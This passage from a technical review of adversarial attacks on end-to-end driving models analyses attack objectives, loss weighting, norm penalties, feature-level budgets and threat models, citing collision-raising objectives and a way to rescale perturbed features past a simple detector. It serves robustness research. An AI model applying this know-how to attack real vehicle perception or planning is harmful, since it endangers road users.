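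Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024 by adding noise at several stages at once. They ran all three objectives against UniAD and VAD, with five iterations and an l-infinity budget of 0.2 for each module. The planning loss increased planning error the most, followed by the summed loss, with separate losses far behind. They suggest that separate losses make the attack too decentralised to disrupt the key parts of the model. They also report that their robust training cut UniAD's planning error under the planning-loss attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies an error of about 6 metres before that training.

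Maximising the planning loss directly should raise it the most. From any given point, a sign step along the gradient of a loss raises that loss at least as much, to first order, as any other step of the same l-infinity size. Maximising the summed loss could do better only over several steps, for instance by leading to a region where the planning loss climbs more steeply.

Planning error is very close to what the planning loss measures, so the ranking partly confirms that an attack does best on the quantity it optimises. The ranking still matters for reading the other results, because Wang and colleagues present planning failures as the main danger but optimise the summed loss. If the ranking holds under their settings, an attacker with the same access and budgets could damage the route more than they report. Someone testing the safety of the planned route should also run the attack with the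 planning loss and keep the worse result. In that run, $N_T$ could follow the occupancy loss, since the planning loss gives no direction for updating it.

The summed loss may still suit other purposes. In robust training, for example, Zhang and colleagues got better results with noise that maximised the summed loss than with noise that maximised the planning loss.

Even the planning loss is only an indirect measure of danger. A large distance from the recorded route may mean that the car stops early on an empty road. Bouzidi and colleagues, who attacked only the inputs of four newer planners (see the previous section), compared objectives under a fixed budget. Ordinary PGD on the planners' training loss produced collision rates between 8.0% and 30.7%. Their own objective leaves out the recorded route and rewards dangerous features of the planned one: driving forward regardless of other vehicles,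 drifting sideways and braking suddenly. It produced more collisions on every planner, with a rate of 38.4% on DiffusionDrive, compared with 9.1% for the training loss and 1.0% without an attack.

### Unequal scales and conflicting gradients

Sign steps remove differences in gradient size between noise terms, but not between the losses in a sum. The attacker adds the losses' gradients before taking the sign, so a loss with large gradients can determine the direction alone.

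Take three pixel values and two losses. The gradient of the mapping loss is $(4, -6, 2)$ and that of the planning loss is $(-0.3, 0.5, 0.1)$. Their sum is $(3.7, -5.5, 2.1)$, with signs plus, minus, plus. A step of 0.1 in these directions changes the planning loss by about

$$0.1 \times (-0.3 - 0.5 + 0.1) = -0.07.$$

The attack has just improved the plan, whereas a step that followed the planning loss alone would have raised that loss by 0.09. If we divide the mapping loss by 20, as a change of units might, and keep the same model and images, the summed gradient becomes $(-0.1, 0.2, 0.2)$. Its signs then match those of the planning loss's gradient, so the step raises the planning loss by the full 0.09.

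The same problem arises in training driving models. *DriveMamba* (2026) describes a model that learns detection, mapping, depth estimation, motion forecasting and planning together, with weights chosen by experiment to bring the losses to the same magnitude. Weights that balance the losses in training may not balance them during an attack, because a loss based on distance can keep growing, while one based on the overlap between two areas has a maximum.

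Losses of equal size can also conflict. Suppose the gradient of the tracking loss is $(1, 1)$ and that of the planning loss is $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, so a signed step of 0.1 changes only the first coordinate and raises each loss by 0.1. Following either gradient alone would raise its loss by 0.2. Doubling the weight of the planning loss gives $(3, -1)$, and the step then raises the planning loss by 0.2 but leaves the tracking loss unchanged. Changing the weights can favour one loss, but no choice of weights raises both by 0.2.

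Cosine similarity measures this kind of agreement. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones (as in the example) and −1 for opposite ones. Bouzidi and colleagues compared the gradients of two attacks with that of a loss built to represent collisions. In two recorded drives, the gradient of their own objective had average similarities of 0.354 and 0.502. The other attack, which maximised the planner's internal training error, had averages of −0.017 and −0.065, so most of its budget went into changes unrelated to collisions.

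Their own objective also contains a conflict, because it rewards both driving forward and braking. When they removed the braking term, the collision rate rose on three of the four planners, with the largest increase from 48.7% to 57.0%. On the fourth it fell from 60.8% to 55.7%. Adding a term to a summed loss can therefore strengthen or weaken the attack, even when every term describes something dangerous.

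### Adjusting the weights during the attack

One remedy is to change the weights as the attack runs. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked models that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration commands. The attack perturbs only the images and looks for a single perturbation that works on every frame of a driving video. For each command $i$ it minimises

$$L_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(m_i(x+\tau) - m_i(x)\big)\Big),$$

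where $m_i$ is the model's command, $\tau$ the perturbation, $d_i$ either 1 or −1 depending on the direction the attacker wants, and $\beta$ a constant set to 2. The loss shrinks as the command moves in the chosen direction. The attack minimises the weighted sum $a_S L_S + a_A L_A$ of the steering and acceleration losses, and both weights start at 0.5.

At each step, the weighting scheme compares two quantities for each command. The first is the current influence $N_i$, the average l2 norm of the weighted gradient $a_i \nabla L_i$. The second is a target that depends on progress. The scheme divides each loss by its starting value and then divides that ratio by the average ratio of the two commands, which gives $q_i$. A command that lags behind has a $q_i$ above 1. The scheme then adjusts $a_i$ to reduce the gap

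$$f_i = \big|N_i - \bar N\, q_i^{\gamma}\big|,$$

where $\bar N$ is the average influence and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the scheme favours the laggard. Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the influences are 1 for steering and 3 for acceleration, averaging 2. The steering loss has fallen to 0.9 of its starting value and the acceleration loss to 0.6, so the average ratio is 0.75 and the values of $q$ are 1.2 for steering and 0.8 for acceleration. With $\gamma = 1$, the targets would be 2.4 and 1.6, and steering would gain weight. Zhang, Keung and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which moves the targets to about 12.4 and 0.2. With $\gamma$ this high, even a small lag in one loss shifts the weights strongly, although a low learning rate spreads the shift over many steps.

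They compared this scheme with equal weights on two models in simulated drives, CILRS and CILR, and on one model, MotionTransformer, in real recordings. Steering error is the average deviation in the chosen direction, and they express the acceleration error as a speed:

| Model | Steering, equal weights | Steering, adaptive | Acceleration, equal weights | Acceleration, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
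| CILRS | 22.2° | 29.2° | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 22.6° | 25.6° | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.08° | 3.54° | 1.13 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

The largest relative gain was in acceleration on the real recordings. In three of those seven videos, the equal-weight attack had pushed acceleration the wrong way, which the adaptive version never did. In one simulated video, the acceleration error grew quickly at first while steering hardly changed. The scheme then shifted weight to steering, and the weights settled after about 600 steps.

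Zhang, Keung and colleagues also ran the attack with one loss at a time, and the results seem at odds with the ranking on UniAD. On CILRS, the steering loss alone produced a steering error of 23.7°, compared with 29.2° for the two losses together. Acceleration showed the same pattern, as did both commands on MotionTransformer. The steering-only attack could have used any perturbation the combined attack found, so its search must have missed better ones, unless the exponential loss is a poor guide to the average error because it changes little when an already large error grows. A second loss can thus help the search even when the attacker cares only about the first. However, steering and acceleration are two outputs of the same network, and are probably more closely related than lane mapping and route planning.

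Applying the scheme to a joint attack would take some care, because *UniAda* uses both losses on the same image perturbation, while in UniAD each noise term gets its own mix of losses. Weights that balance the five gradients at the images may leave the three at the agent features unbalanced. The scheme is also designed to make equal progress on all objectives, so an attacker interested only in the route would do better to set the other weights to zero.

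### Intermediate losses without intermediate noise

The module-wise attack sums losses from several stages and adds perturbations at several stages, but either can be done without the other. The planning-loss attack of Zhang and colleagues perturbs several stages but uses one loss. Work on a defence called diffusion-based purification uses several losses but perturbs only the input. This defence adds random noise to an image, removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. The aim is to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the random noise.

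PGD on the classifier's loss must backpropagate through the whole cleaning process, which can amount to thousands of network layers. If each of ten cleaning steps halves the gradient, only about a thousandth of it reaches the input. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, but rounding errors and the defence's randomness can change the sign of a gradient this small. A loss computed after the third cleaning step would pass back through only three halvings, so an eighth of its gradient would reach the input.

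Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, used this idea. The classifier itself is of little use halfway through, because it has learned from clean images and the intermediate ones are still noisy. They therefore compared the image at each noise level on the way in, $x_t$, with the reconstruction at the same level on the way out, $x'_t$, and maximised

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda L_{dev}, \qquad L_{dev} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

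where $L_{cls}$ is the classification loss, $d$ a distance and $\alpha(t)$ a weight for each step. The second term drives the reconstruction away from the original. The constant $\lambda$ sets a trade-off much like the one in the summed loss. If it is too small, the vanishing gradient remains a problem, and if it is too large, the attack distorts the image without steering it towards a wrong label.

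One purified classifier labelled 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest earlier attack and 46.88% under DiffAttack, with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Kang and colleagues also varied the positions of the intermediate losses while keeping their number fixed. Spreading them over the whole process worked better than placing them all in its first or last third.

The drop of nearly 24 points cannot all be credited to the intermediate losses. DiffAttack also computed exact gradients, one segment of the process at a time to save memory, while the earlier attack used an approximation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later work identified this approximation as flawed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) ran PGD with exact gradients through the whole process and found two such defences weaker than first claimed. *DiffBreak* (Kassis,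 Hengartner and Yu, 2024) likewise attributes much of the apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once. It reports that the defence collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

Recent practice has returned to a final-stage loss. The attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of purifiers for the web pages that AI agents read, minimises a single loss on the final decision to push it towards an output the attacker has chosen. It passes exact gradients through every denoising step and averages over several random draws. Running the attack for longer, up to 180 iterations with one restart, lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another.

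Vanishing gradients are a much weaker reason for using intermediate losses in UniAD than in DiffAttack. UniAD has five stages rather than hundreds of denoising steps, and its bird's-eye-view feature gives the planning loss's gradient a short path back to the camera encoder.

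## Keeping the noise small: projection, norm penalties and a budget for each stage

Noise of unlimited size could break any model, for instance by replacing the camera images with static. Wang and colleagues limit it both by projection and with a noise penalty, which they subtract from the summed loss:

$$L_{adv} = L_{att} - \sum_{i \in \{I,A,M,T,E\}} \sigma_i \,\|N_i\|_2.$$

The weight $\sigma_i$ is the penalty per unit of noise in term $N_i$. Wang and colleagues set it to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ for the images and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for each of the other four terms, without giving a reason for either value.

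Projection sets a hard limit on the noise but doesn't penalize noise within it, so any entry whose gradient keeps the same sign ends up at the limit. A norm penalty sets no limit and instead subtracts the weighted norm of the noise from the summed loss that the attacker maximizes. With a weight of 0.1, raising the norm from 5 to 6 subtracts another 0.1, so the attacker benefits only if the summed loss rises by more than that.

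### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Lagrange multipliers connect the two methods. If the largest loss $L(\delta)$ under the limit $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ lies at the limit, then at that point

$$\nabla L(\delta) = \lambda \,\nabla \|\delta\|.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the highest achievable loss rises as the budget grows. A penalty uses the same condition but fixes $\lambda$ in advance instead of the budget.

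Suppose an attacker chooses a single noise value $\delta \ge 0$ to maximize the loss $6\delta - \delta^2$ within a budget of 1. The best choice is $\delta = 1$, where the slope of the loss is 4, so $\lambda = 4$. An attacker who drops the budget and subtracts a penalty of $4\delta$ from the loss also arrives at $\delta = 1$. A penalty weight of 5 would give $\delta = 0.5$, and a weight of 1 would give $\delta = 2.5$.

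The match can fail when the loss curves upwards. For the loss $\delta^2$ and a budget of 1, the best choice is again $\delta = 1$, with a slope of 2. But the penalised objective $\delta^2 - 2\delta$ is lowest there. If the attack starts with $\delta$ below 1, $\delta$ shrinks to zero, and if it starts above 1, $\delta$ grows without limit. The loss of a neural network can curve either way, so an attack that relies on a penalty alone may produce no noise or far too much, a problem that projection avoids.

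The best-known penalty in this field comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen label, and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs that label. They call this equivalent to the constrained problem, in the sense that some value of $c$ gives the same solution. Dividing the formula by $c$ shows that $1/c$ plays the role of $\sigma$. The objectives differ in one important way, though. Carlini and Wagner's preferred $f$ stops falling once the attack has succeeded, after which only the norm is left to reduce. The summed loss of a driving model has no such stopping point.

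Finding the right $c$ takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that worked, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimisation steps in each. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best $c$ for individual MNIST digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000.

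They replaced the penalty with a projection whose radius changes. After each step, their attack places the perturbed image on a sphere around the original. The sphere shrinks by a small factor if the classifier is already wrong and grows otherwise. The attack took under 10 minutes for 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's.

An attack can also adjust the penalty weight as it runs. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Rony, Granger and colleagues raise the weight on misclassification while the classifier is still right and lower it once the classifier is wrong. Updating the weight at every step made it jump, so they averaged it over recent steps. On one MNIST digit, averaging cut the l2 norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

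Cinà and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget attacks, which maximize the error within a limit on the perturbation's size, from minimum-norm attacks, which find the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. The module-wise attack is a fixed-budget attack with a penalty borrowed from minimum-norm attacks. A true minimum-norm version would need a clear definition of failure, which a planned route doesn't provide. One possible definition is a planned route at least two metres from the recorded one.

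In a joint attack, each budget has its own multiplier, so the five weights are in effect guesses about how much extra noise helps the attack at each place. Wang and colleagues penalize a unit of noise 25 times more heavily at the interfaces than on the images. They use the same weights for every scene, although experience with classifiers suggests the right values vary widely.

### Why the penalty barely changes a sign step

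How much the weights matter depends on the update rule. The gradient of the penalty with respect to one entry $N_{i,j}$ of a noise term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial N_{i,j}} \,\sigma_i \|N_i\|_2 = \sigma_i \,\frac{N_{i,j}}{\|N_i\|_2},$$

which is the weight times that entry's share of the norm. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the summed loss for the same entry, the sign step follows

$$\mathrm{sgn}\Big(g_j - \sigma_i \frac{N_{i,j}}{\|N_i\|_2}\Big).$$

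The penalty reverses the step only if the attack gradient points towards more noise in that entry and is smaller than the penalty gradient.

Suppose the noise is $(3, -4)$, with a norm of 5, and the weight $\sigma_i$ is 0.1. The penalty gradient is then $(0.06, -0.08)$. If the attack gradient is $(0.05, -0.50)$, subtracting the penalty gradient gives $(-0.01, -0.42)$. The first entry of the noise shrinks, while the second takes the same step as it would without a penalty. Noise of $(0.3, -0.4)$ would give the same penalty gradient, because the gradient depends only on each entry's share of the norm. The l2 norm of the penalty gradient is always $\sigma_i$, however large or small the noise is.

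With millions of entries, each share becomes tiny. Wang and colleagues do not report how strongly their penalty acts, but an independent estimate needs only their weights and the size of the images. Six colour images of 1,600 by 900 pixels contain

$$d = 6 \times 1600 \times 900 \times 3 = 25{,}920{,}000$$

values. If every value is at the limit $\epsilon$, the norm is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and each share is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 1 in 5,091. The penalty gradient for each value is then

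$$\frac{8 \times 10^{-6}}{5091} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-9},$$

whatever the budget. The same calculation for the other noise terms, using the sizes of UniAD's intermediate representations, gives larger values:

| Noise on | Entries | Weight | Penalty gradient per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| six camera images | 25,920,000 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| map features | 76,800 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
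| agent features, 20 road users | 5,120 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| one query of 256 numbers | 256 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

For the images, typical attack gradients are presumably much larger than this. If they averaged $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ per value, moving all 26 million values by the full 8 brightness levels, each in the direction that raises the loss, would increase the summed loss by only about 0.33, to first order. That seems too small to explain why image noise reduces UniAD's tracking score almost to zero. The penalty can still outweigh the attack gradient at pixels that hardly affect the model, such as those in a patch of empty sky.

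Even there, the penalty does not remove the noise. If a pixel value has an attack gradient of zero and its noise is at the limit of 8, the penalty moves the noise in steps of about 2.5, to 5.5, 2.9 and 0.4. The next step overshoots to −2.1, and the noise then alternates between 0.4 and −2.1 until the attack ends.

Carlini and Wagner had a different problem with a penalty on the l-infinity norm. Only the largest entry contributes to this norm, so the gradient penalises that entry alone and the optimisation keeps switching between two nearly equal entries. They instead penalised the amount by which each entry exceeds a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all entries were below it. The gradient of that penalty is the same for every entry over the threshold and does not shrink as more entries exceed it, so it would influence a sign step much more than Wang and colleagues' l2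 penalty would.

*RobustE2E* drops the penalty from its version of the attack and keeps only projection. Judging by the estimate above, this probably made little difference to the image noise. In practice, the budgets determine how much noise the attack uses.

### What a budget of 0.2 means

*RobustE2E* notes that there is no empirical guideline for how large a perturbation of intermediate features should be. It therefore tries several limits and reports results for one, 0.2, which it applies to the images and all the features alike. Zhang and colleagues also attack with 0.2 at every module, but use different budgets to train UniAD:

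| Use | Images | Each of the four interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by Wang and colleagues | 8 | not stated |
| Attack in *RobustE2E* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training by Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The missing entry matters, because no one can repeat Wang and colleagues' attack exactly without knowing the budgets for the features.

Even for images, a budget must specify a unit as well as a norm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is 51 of the usual 255 brightness levels, which is plainly visible. Many vision models subtract an average colour and divide by a typical spread of about 57 levels, so 0.2 in their units is about 11 levels. UniAD's published settings subtract the average but do not divide, so 0.2 would be a fifth of one level. Rounding the image to whole brightness levels would erase noise that small, so the attacker would have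 to add it after the software has loaded the image.

*RobustE2E* gives no unit for the 0.2, although it describes the budget in a test on a small robot car as 0.01 "relative to 255", or about 2.5 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues tried image budgets up to 3.2 in their training experiments, which is too large for a scale from 0 to 1, so their numbers are probably in the model's own units. For UniAD, that would make the training budget of 0.8 less than one brightness level.

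Converting a budget from one norm to another can go wrong too. Zhang and colleagues derive limits of 240 for their l1 attack and 288,000 for their l2 attack from the l-infinity budget of 0.2. These figures fit the opposite order, since the l2 norm is $0.2 \times \sqrt{1600 \times 900} = 240$ and the l1 norm is $0.2 \times 1600 \times 900 = 288{,}000$. Both count only one colour channel of one camera. If the l2 limit of 240 covers all six colour images, spreading it evenly allows a change of about 0.05 per value, a quarter of the l-infinity budget. An l2 attack can then look weak simply because its budget is smaller.

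### Features have no natural scale

Brightness values in a camera image run from 0 to 255, but an intermediate representation has no fixed range. Suppose one stage outputs 2 and the next multiplies it by 3. If training had instead produced an output of 200 and a multiplier of 0.03, the result would still be 6. Noise of 0.2 at the interface changes the result by 0.6 in the first model and by 0.006 in the second. The two models behave identically without noise, but under a fixed budget the second looks a hundred times more robust.

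Differences of this size do occur. Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a defence that divides a network's final scores by a constant during training. With a constant of 100, the network compensated by producing larger scores, whose l1 norm averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) saw the same danger in training on perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. A model could make noise of a fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they normalised the embeddings to mean 0 and variance 1.

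The same shortcut could affect robust training of a driving model if the interface budget stays at 0.1 while the features can grow. UniAD is partly protected because the layers that produce its agent and map queries end with a normalisation step. However, such steps usually include a learned scale, so training could still enlarge the features. Comparing feature sizes before and after training would show whether they had grown.

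### Budgets relative to feature size

An obvious remedy is to set each budget as a fraction of the typical feature size. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, did this for a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. After normalisation, each entry has an average square of 1, so a sentence represented by $D$ numbers has an expected squared norm of $D$. They set the l2 budget to

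$$\epsilon = \alpha \sqrt{D}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the noise would be about as large as the sentence's representation and could change its meaning. The experiments used 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the language and dataset, after testing values from 0.001 to 0.1.

This budget grows with the length of the sentence, so it would also suit UniAD's agent features, whose number depends on the traffic. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the l2 budget would be 2.8 for a scene with 12 road users and 5.5 for one with 48, while the allowed change per number would stay the same.

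If UniAD's features have a typical size of about 1, as the normalisation step suggests, then by the same formula an l-infinity budget of 0.2 allows noise with $\alpha = 0.2$, twice the largest value that Yasunaga and colleagues tried. This suggests that 0.2 is not a small change for a feature, although they wanted noise that left a sentence's meaning intact, and an attacker does not have that aim.

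If features are not normalised, a tester can measure their spread on clean data. If the numbers at one interface typically vary by 0.5 and those at another by 20, a budget of 0.2 is 40% of the spread at the first and 1% at the second. Budgets of 0.025 and 1 would each be 5% of the spread at their interface.

Perturbations of equal relative size can still have different effects, because the next stage may ignore one direction in the feature space and amplify another. This also affects how an attacker would best divide a shared budget between stages. It is more practical to compare the interface noise with the change that image noise already causes. A tester could run the input-only attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels and measure how far the agent features move. If they typically move by 0.5, a further 0.2 at the interface is a modest addition, but if they move by only 0.02, the interface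 noise lets the attacker change the features in ways that image noise does not.

Zhang and colleagues chose their training budgets by experiment instead. They varied one budget at a time, doubling it at each step, and measured UniAD's planning error under an input-only attack. For all five noise terms, the error was lowest at the chosen budget, where it was 1.72 metres, and rose on either side. The best training budget is near 0.1 at each of the four interfaces, but the steps were coarse enough that the best values could differ fourfold between interfaces. A budget that works well in training is also not necessarily a realistic limit on an attacker.

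Any single set of budgets is partly arbitrary, so results over a range of budgets are more informative. Cinà and colleagues recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the size of the perturbation, partly because an attack that keeps failing even with a very large budget probably contains a mistake. A full plot for five budgets would need five axes, but a tester could instead multiply all five by the same factor, increase it from zero, and plot the planning error against that factor.

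### What "imperceptible" can mean for a feature

For images, a small budget is an imperfect proxy for whether people can see the change. Better measures include CIEDE2000, a formula for colour differences that follows human vision. According to Rony and colleagues, people generally cannot see a difference below 1 on this scale but notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Projection is difficult with such measures, but the self-adjusting weights used by Rony and colleagues can handle them.

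"Imperceptible" needs another meaning for features, because nobody looks at a list of 256 learned numbers. A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so Miyato and colleagues presented their method only as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defense against attackers. *RobustE2E* aims for noise that is imperceptible and evades detection, but its objective contains no term for either, so only the budget limits the noise.

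One possible definition is that an automatic check cannot distinguish perturbed features from clean ones. A small budget does not guarantee this. Suppose a stage rescales every query of 256 numbers to mean 0 and variance 1 before passing it on. Each clean query then has an l2 norm of exactly 16. Noise of plus or minus 0.2 in every entry, unrelated to the query's values, raises the norm to about 16.3, which a one-line check would catch. An attacker who knew about the check could rescale the perturbed query to a norm of 16 and lose little of the effect. To evade a more sophisticated detector, the attacker would have to add that detector's score to the attack, as a penalty or as a constraint with its own multiplier.

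Noise could also be defined as small if the boxes, lanes and forecasts decoded from the perturbed features look normal. An engineer watching the display would then notice nothing, even if the noise had a large norm. Noise that targets the planning loss may come close to meeting this definition, since it left the forecasts for other road users almost intact.

The strictest definition requires that some real camera image could have produced the perturbed features. Such noise would make the later stages respond as if the car were in a different but possible scene. None of the budgets in the table enforces this condition.

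## Who could change an intermediate representation

A budget limits how much an attacker may change the data at an interface, but the attacker must first be able to change it. In a joint attack on UniAD, the attacker must know the model's parameters and be able to add noise to the camera images and at four interfaces inside the model while it is running. Wang and colleagues treat the data passing between modules as a potential vulnerability, but do not describe an attacker who could change it.

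The attack also needs ground truth, because its stage losses compare the model's outputs with annotated vehicles and lanes, and with the route that the recorded car later drove. On a real road, nobody has these annotations, and the car has not yet driven the route. An attacker can instead use the model's own clean output as the reference and push the perturbed output away from it, as Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. Computing time is a harder obstacle, because ten iterations take at least ten forward and ten backward passes through the whole model, and the attacker would have to finish them before the car acts on the images.

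### A practical threat or a worst-case test

Suppose a joint attack in an experiment moves the planned route by five metres. As a worst-case test, this shows that some change within the budgets makes the model's route this wrong, even if nobody could ever make that change. The experiment alone cannot show that somebody could do the same to a car in traffic, because that also depends on who has access, how fast the attack runs and whether any check would catch it.

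Worst-case results also support inferences in only one direction. A joint attacker can leave the interface noise at zero, so every input-only attack is also a joint attack. If a thorough joint attack cannot move the route by more than half a metre, an input-only attack with the same image budget should not be able to either. But if the joint attack moves the route by five metres, an input-only attack might still barely move it.

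Such results also do not predict what ordinary faults would do. When Tu and colleagues replaced their optimised noise with random noise of the same maximum size, the random noise did not impair object detection.

### Split computing

In some systems, an intermediate representation leaves the device, where an outsider might reach it. A phone may be too weak to run a large image classifier, and sending every photograph to a server takes bandwidth. In split computing, the phone runs the early layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. Designers often add a compressing layer, called a bottleneck, just before the split to reduce the amount of data sent.

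Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, studied an attacker who intercepts these messages and alters them without either side noticing. If $g$ is the phone's part of the network and $f$ the server's, which gives each class a score, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max f(g(x)+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \sigma.$$

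An attacker on the network between the phone and the server controls only one interface. The threat model assumes that this network is insecure. If the link had working encryption and authentication, the attacker would have to break into the phone or the server instead. A gradient attack also requires a copy of the server's half of the model.

The paper's main theorem compares noise on the image with noise on the message. It measures damage by mutual information: $I(Y;T)$ is the amount by which knowing the representation $T$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. With eight equally likely classes, a representation that always identifies the class carries 3 bits. The distortion is the label information that the input $X$ contains but the representation lacks:

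$$I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T).$$

Let $X_{adv}$ be a perturbed image, $T'$ the representation that the phone computes from it, and $T_{adv}$ a representation that the attacker has perturbed directly. The theorem assumes that both attacks cause the same distortion. Rearranged, this condition is

$$I(Y;T_{adv}) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(X_{adv};Y).$$

Noise cannot add label information to an image, so the right-hand side is never negative. It follows that

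$$I(Y;T') \le I(Y;T_{adv}),$$

which means that the latent attack leaves at least as much label information as the image attack. The same argument applies to two layers of one network, with the earlier layer in place of the image. At equal distortion, deeper representations should therefore be more robust.

Suppose the clean image carries 3 bits, noise on the image destroys half a bit, and the network loses 1 more bit on the way to the representation. The image attack then leaves 1.5 bits, while a latent attack with a distortion of 1 bit leaves 2 bits. The image attack does more harm because its distortion counts only the bit lost inside the network and leaves out the half bit lost in the image. The inequality is correct but follows almost directly from this way of measuring distortion.

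Zhang, Abdi and colleagues then ran PGD on a small classifier of handwritten digits, which was 99.42% accurate without noise. They perturbed either the image or the output of the second of three convolutional layers, with the same l-infinity budget:

| Epsilon | Accuracy, noise on the image | Accuracy, noise on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68% | 98.89% |
| 0.05 | 78.64% | 88.63% |
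| 0.08 | 13.54% | 52.26% |
| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% |

Larger tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly, six networks and ten attacks. The success rate is the share of these photographs that the attack causes the network to misclassify. With a budget of 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded more often on the images than on the representation. With 0.003, the same was true of three selected attacks on all six networks. The gap depended on depth and on the size of the budget, as these success rates for PGD show:

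| Network and epsilon | Image | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

At the larger budget, noise after the first or third block was almost as effective as noise on the image, and only the last block remained hard to attack.

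Compressing the representation in ResNet152 to a 12-channel bottleneck made latent attacks less successful and reduced accuracy only slightly. With only 3 channels, accuracy fell to 70% and most of the attacks became more successful again. Storing each number with less precision gave less protection than a bottleneck. Against a network without a bottleneck, an attack that uses only the predicted label worked almost equally well on the image and on the representation.

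### Equal epsilon is not equal distortion

The theorem assumes equal distortion, but the experiments used equal epsilon. These conditions differ because features have no natural scale. Enlarging the features and shrinking the next layer's weights to match would make the latent attack look weaker, even though the representation would carry the same information.

The digit experiment offers a check on the premise. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues estimated the mutual information with five methods, one of which, MINE, gave 1.19 for the image attack and 1.62 for the latent attack at an epsilon of 0.10. For the distortions to be equal, the noise would have to erase the difference of 0.43 from the images themselves, about a fifth of the 2.08 that MINE gave for the weakest latent attack. But a handwritten digit is still easy to read when each pixel changes by at most a tenth of the range from black to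 white, so the images probably lost almost no label information. If so, the distortions were unequal, and the theorem does not explain the difference in accuracy.

Mutual information is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. If noise made a classifier label every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, you could still work out the digit from its label, but every label would be wrong. Something similar probably happened under the strongest image attack, since an accuracy of 1.22% is far below the 10% expected from guessing.

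Even among the ImageNet attacks, epsilon had two meanings. In l-infinity attacks it limited the largest change to any number, and in l2 attacks it limited the mean squared change. An epsilon of 0.01 therefore allowed a typical change of 0.1 in an l2 attack, ten times the maximum in an l-infinity attack.

In the experiments, changing each number in a late representation by 0.003 often does less harm than changing every pixel by 0.003, but this doesn't establish that interfaces are safer than inputs in general. A fairer test would scale the allowed change in the representation to the size of its features.

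### Cooperative perception

Cars that share sensor information can detect a pedestrian even when a parked van blocks one car's view. In the most common research design, each car turns its sensor readings into a bird's-eye-view feature map and broadcasts it. The receiving car merges the incoming maps with its own and then detects objects. A malicious participant can therefore change an intermediate representation in another car's model just by sending a message.

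Tu and colleagues tested this in 2021 on simulated lidar scans, which measure distance with laser light. The attacker added noise of at most 0.1 to each number in its own map. Average precision, a detection score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, fell sharply when few cars took part:

| Cars, including the attacker | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2% | 7.6% |
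| 4 | 89.9% | 52.3% |
| 6 | 92.9% | 76.2% |

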